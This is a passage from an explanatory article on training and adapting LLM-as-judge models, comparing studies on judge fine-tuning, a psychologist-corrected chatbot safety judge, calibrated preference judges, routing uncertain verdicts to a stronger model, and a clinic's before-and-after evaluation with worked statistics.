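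Swap consistency rose by 0.6 to 2.5 points after adaptation. On RewardBench it went from 92.35% to 94.82%, but most of the additional consistent pairs were wrong. The share of pairs the judge decided consistently but incorrectly rose from 3.1% to 4.8%.

Qian and colleagues designed the method for human-labelled examples but simulated some of them in their experiment. Some source datasets had correct answers but no answer pairs, so they had Qwen2.5-72B write incorrect ones. They then kept only the pairs where the panel's verdict matched the label. Like the filter that Wang and colleagues used for PandaLM's training data, this tends to remove hard pairs, including ones that the panel got wrong because it lacked a fact, so a clinic that adapted a judge this way could lose the examples it most needed.

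The judge probably learned more from the panel's transcripts than from its verdicts. In the general training stage, Qian and colleagues compared several kinds of training data on the same base model. RM-Bench accuracy was 72.3% before any training, 76.3% after training on verdicts alone, 77.6% with one model's reasoning added, and 83.8% with the panel's full discussion. This fits the prediction that a judge learns more from explanations than from labels, although it may have learned a way of checking answers instead of new facts. They haven't made the same comparison for the adaptation step, and they suggest adapting on verdicts alone as future work.

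General training, including reinforcement learning, had already raised RM-Bench accuracy by 15 points, so adaptation may have had little left to fix. A judge that starts with the wrong criterion could gain far more from adaptation. Qian and colleagues chose LoRA partly to preserve the judge's general skills, but they don't report how a judge adapted to one benchmark performs on the others.

### A judge corrected by a psychologist

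*aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) fine-tunes Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google, to judge the psychological safety of chatbots, a field where specialists' standards matter a great deal. The judge scores single messages from 0 to 5 on six criteria, including empathy, safe advice and crisis handling, and flags messages where the user seems to be in crisis.

The paper calls the judge "psychologist-corrected", but no psychologist wrote its training labels. Three general models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored 3,000 chatbot messages. One psychologist, who had helped design the scale, scored 201. Keeman and Keeman used those ratings to decide how far to trust each model on each criterion. For empathy, the training target was

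target = 0.25 · GPT + 0.60 · Claude + 0.15 · Gemini

They then used LoRA to train Gemma to reproduce the blended scores. Most of the measures below are intraclass correlations, which equal 1 when two sets of scores match exactly and fall when the scores differ in order or level.

| Agreement with the blended target | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Empathy | 0.50 | 0.71 |
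| Crisis handling | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Boundaries | 0.78 | 0.735 |
| Advice | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Crisis flag (kappa) | 0.65 | 0.82 |

Fine-tuning clearly moved the judge toward its target on most criteria, though it got slightly worse on advice and boundaries. These results cover all 3,000 messages, including the ones the training examples came from, so they show how well the judge learned its target but are weak evidence of how it would judge new conversations.

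Keeman and Keeman also don't report how well the fine-tuned judge agrees with people. They kept the psychologist's main ratings out of the training data, but compared only the blended target with them. Relative to a plain average of the three models, blending reduced the average overrating of empathy from 0.21 points to 0.01. It also reduced the typical error on crisis handling from 0.74 to 0.52, but the crisis-handling result is based on about 11 messages. Some improvement was likely because the same psychologist's ratings had guided the choice of weights. Keeman and Keeman call their results directional and are running a study with more raters.

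They also write that, because of how they built the target, the judge "grades more faithfully than any single frontier judge." This is inconsistent with their own figures, in which the fine-tuned judge's overall score had a correlation of 0.75 with the target, compared with about 0.82 for both GPT-5.4 mini and Claude.

One example shows how the labels limit what a judge can learn. A user was in immediate danger of self-harm, and the chatbot replied warmly but didn't direct the person to help. The psychologist gave the reply 0 for empathy, while the lowest score from the three models was 4. Any weighted average of the models' scores would therefore be at least 4, and more training on that target would only have taught the judge to repeat the models' mistake.

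The first of the judge's two earlier versions almost stopped reporting crises, and kappa for the crisis flag fell from 0.65 to 0.03, because it had learned to end its output after the six scores and leave out the flag, which came last. Keeman and Keeman moved the flag for the second version, which solved the problem. But that version's training data included every example of an unsafe message three times, and 92% of those examples involved poor advice or boundaries. It became too harsh on both, and agreement on advice fell to 0.14. For the final version, they repeated only the rarer kinds of failure. A clinic that fills its training set with dangerous answers could likewise end up with a judge that rates safe answers as dangerous.

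### Newer answers and unseen questions

Singh and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they scored their judges before training and tested them on new questions. The table shows their largest judge, Mistral-24B, on olympiad-style mathematics. The score is the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders, so a judge that guessed independently in each order would get 25%.

| Training | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
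|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Older models' answers | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Newer models' answers | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Older answers, then newer ones | 66.8% | 66.1% |

Training on the task raised a judge's score on newer models' answers by 27 points, even when it was trained only on older models' answers. Retraining from scratch on newer answers added another 4.4 points. The paper's text gives this second gain as 7.6 points, which doesn't match its published scores. The retrained judge lost only 2.3 points on older answers, so it could replace the old one.

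Continuing to train an existing judge on newer answers takes less compute than retraining it. For Mistral-24B, this recovered only 0.7 of the 4.4 points. It recovered 3.3 of 7.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B and nothing for Ministral-8B. Singh and colleagues write that after continued training, two of the three judges had almost nothing left to gain from retraining, but their published scores on unseen questions don't support this. Continued training also lowered two of the judges' scores on older answers by between one and two points. With about 2,500 pairs in each test, differences that small may be due to chance.

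The training method mattered more than the age of the answers. The scores above come from direct preference optimisation, which trains a judge to favour a correct evaluation of a pair over an incorrect one. Supervised fine-tuning raised Mistral-24B's score on older answers only from 40.8% to 47.5%, and it also did badly in Yu and colleagues' experiment. So a poor result after fine-tuning may come from the training method, even if the labels are good.

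Training also created the difference in accuracy between training questions and unseen ones. Before training, Mistral-24B scored almost the same on new answers to the training questions (41.0%) as on unseen questions (40.8%). After training on older models' answers, it scored 76.6% on the training questions and 68.6% on the unseen ones, a gap of eight points.

The gains were smaller on MMLU-Pro, whose multiple-choice questions depend more on knowledge. Training on older models' answers raised Mistral-24B's score by 16 points on MMLU-Pro and 28 in mathematics, and Ministral-8B's by 17 and 23. This may be because training teaches a judge how to check an answer more easily than it teaches new facts. But the mathematics training set had 70,000 examples and the MMLU-Pro set only 10,000, which could also explain the difference.

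### Higher scores without the task's own data

Training on a task's own data doesn't always produce the best judge for that task. The judges in *Judging with Confidence* beat PandaLM-7B on PandaLM's test set, although none had trained on PandaLM's data.

The researchers wanted a judge that would estimate how many people prefer each answer. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B on questions and answers from JudgeLM's data. Their best method was reinforcement learning with the reward

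reward = 1 − (p − y)²

where p is the judge's stated probability that answer B is better, and y is 1 if an annotator preferred B and 0 otherwise. On average, the reward is highest when p equals the true share of annotators who prefer B. If 70% prefer B, a judge that states 0.7 earns an average of 0.79, while one that states complete certainty earns 0.70. The "annotators" here were one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers asked to answer as people with different backgrounds.

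On PandaLM's human-labelled test, the Gemma judge matched 73.2% of the labels and the Qwen judge 73.0%. The paper compares these scores with 59.3% for PandaLM-7B. Training also raised consistency. On a test built from JudgeLM's data, the Qwen judge was 90.1% consistent when the answers were swapped. Without this training, the same model was 50% to 74% consistent, depending on the method used to get a probability from it.

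The 14-point lead over PandaLM is probably overstated, because the 59.3% comes from the two-order rule, and the paper doesn't mention judging PandaLM's pairs in both orders. If the new judges saw each pair once, the fairer comparison is with the 69.0% that Huang and colleagues reported, which makes the lead about four points.

Much of the remaining difference may come from newer base models, but the paper has no scores on PandaLM's test for Gemma or Qwen without judge training. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, in which Qwen3-8B without judge training matched 70.1% of PandaLM's labels and PandaLM-7B matched 65.8%.

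Training still helped FairJudge-8B, which starts from a related model, Qwen3-VL-8B. It raised agreement with PandaLM's labels from 69.6% to 76.8%. The training examples came from JudgeLM-style records and included written criteria, swapped answers, and pairs of tasks in which the judge had to score and compare the same answers. The gain therefore shows the value of varied training for judges in general, not what a few hundred examples from one task would add.

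Broad training may be enough for PandaLM's test, which leaves out the knowledge-heavy items, because JudgeLM's labels reward similar qualities. On the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, the Gemma and Qwen judges from *Judging with Confidence* both scored 39.6%, far above PandaLM's 9.1% but well below the 51.3% of Skywork 8B, another fine-tuned judge. Neither result rules out that specialists' labels would help in a field such as medicine.

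### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger model

Instead of retraining a judge, a developer can pass its least certain verdicts to a stronger model, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4. If f is the share of cases sent on, then

accuracy = (1 − f) · a_keep + f · a_sent

where a_keep is the small judge's accuracy on the cases it keeps and a_sent is the stronger model's accuracy on the rest. The method works if the small judge is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong and the stronger model gets them right.

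Huang and colleagues tried this with JudgeLM-7B and Auto-J-13B. The table shows JudgeLM's results on two tests with human labels. The random column shows the expected accuracy if GPT-4 judged a randomly chosen half.

| Test | JudgeLM alone | Random half to GPT-4 | Uncertain half to GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM test | 68.2% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J test | 45.3% | 51.1% | 54.1% | 56.9% |

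Sending GPT-4 the half of cases JudgeLM is least sure about adds about three points over sending a random half on both tests. On PandaLM's test, this nearly matches GPT-4 at half the cost. JudgeLM was right on 79.8% of the cases it kept there, so its confidence is informative. The formula implies that GPT-4 was right on about 70% of the cases it received, compared with 75.8% overall, so some cases were evidently hard for both models.

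The 96.4% that JudgeLM reached with GPT-4's help on SALAD-Bench, the safety test, is less reliable. Huang and colleagues report elsewhere that JudgeLM was right on 91.6% of the cases in its more certain half. Even if GPT-4 had judged the other half perfectly, the total would have been only 95.8%. Auto-J's figures conflict by a wider margin, so it is unclear how much GPT-4's help improves results on safety.

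The accuracy of a judge's confident verdicts also depends on the test. On Auto-J's test, only 56.3% of the more confident half of JudgeLM's verdicts were right. A developer who saw only the confidence scores could not tell that these verdicts were wrong so often.

Confidence-based routing fails when a judge is confident but wrong. A judge that has learned to reward clarity may be highly confident about the warfarin pair because one answer is so much clearer than the other, and the pair would then never reach the stronger model. Retraining could fix that mistake, and it can be combined with routing, which could help when the judge's confidence is low. Huang and colleagues also suggest sending uncertain cases to human evaluators, which would keep patients' questions inside the clinic, but they didn't test this.

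### A before-and-after check

A clinic can find out whether retraining worked by testing the old and new judges on labelled pairs that it kept out of the training data. Suppose it has 200 such pairs. The old judge matches the pharmacists on 110 (0.55) and the new one on 144 (0.72). The 95% margin of error for an accuracy p on n pairs is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives 7 points for the old judge and 6 for the new one. The old judge's accuracy is therefore probably between 0.48 and 0.62, and the new judge's between 0.66 and 0.78.

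Because both judges saw the same pairs, the clinic can also count how many verdicts training corrected and how many it spoiled.

| | New judge right | New judge wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge right | 96 | 14 | 110 |
| Old judge wrong | 48 | 42 | 90 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

Training corrected 48 verdicts and made 14 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 34 pairs, or 17 points. The margin of error on that gain is about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 14 pairs that the judge now gets wrong are worth reading because the errors may share a cause, such as the new judge choosing any answer that contains a warning.

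The 200 pairs need new questions as well as new answers. If the clinic reused its training questions and its judge had the same eight-point gap as Mistral-24B, the judge's accuracy on new questions would be about 0.64, and the real gain would be nine points instead of 17. The clinic also learns less from several pairs built from one question than from the same number built from different questions, so 200 different questions are best.

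New questions about the same drugs can't show whether the judge learned the criterion or memorised some interactions. To test this, the clinic could draw half of the pairs from drug combinations in the training data and half from combinations that aren't in it. An accuracy of 0.72 on both halves would suggest that the judge learned something general. If it scored 0.82 on the familiar combinations and 0.62 on the others, it probably learned particular facts, and the clinic should expect mistakes when a new drug comes up. With 100 pairs in each half, the margins of error are about 8 and 10 points, so a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

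The clinic could also test a current general model on the same 200 pairs, with the safety criterion in its prompt. If that model scores 0.75 without fine-tuning, the clinic may not need a fine-tuned judge.

Finally, the clinic should rerun the test it used before retraining, including the swap test. Suppose the old judge matched a copy editor on 80% of 200 pairs labelled for clarity, and the new one matches on 68%. That drop may be right for a judge of safety, since the pharmacists and the editor sometimes want different answers. But it would be a problem if another team still used the judge to compare how clearly two chatbots write. If the clinic trained with LoRA, the original weights haven't changed, so it can keep both judges with little extra storage, applying the LoRA correction for questions about safety and leaving it out for questions about clarity.
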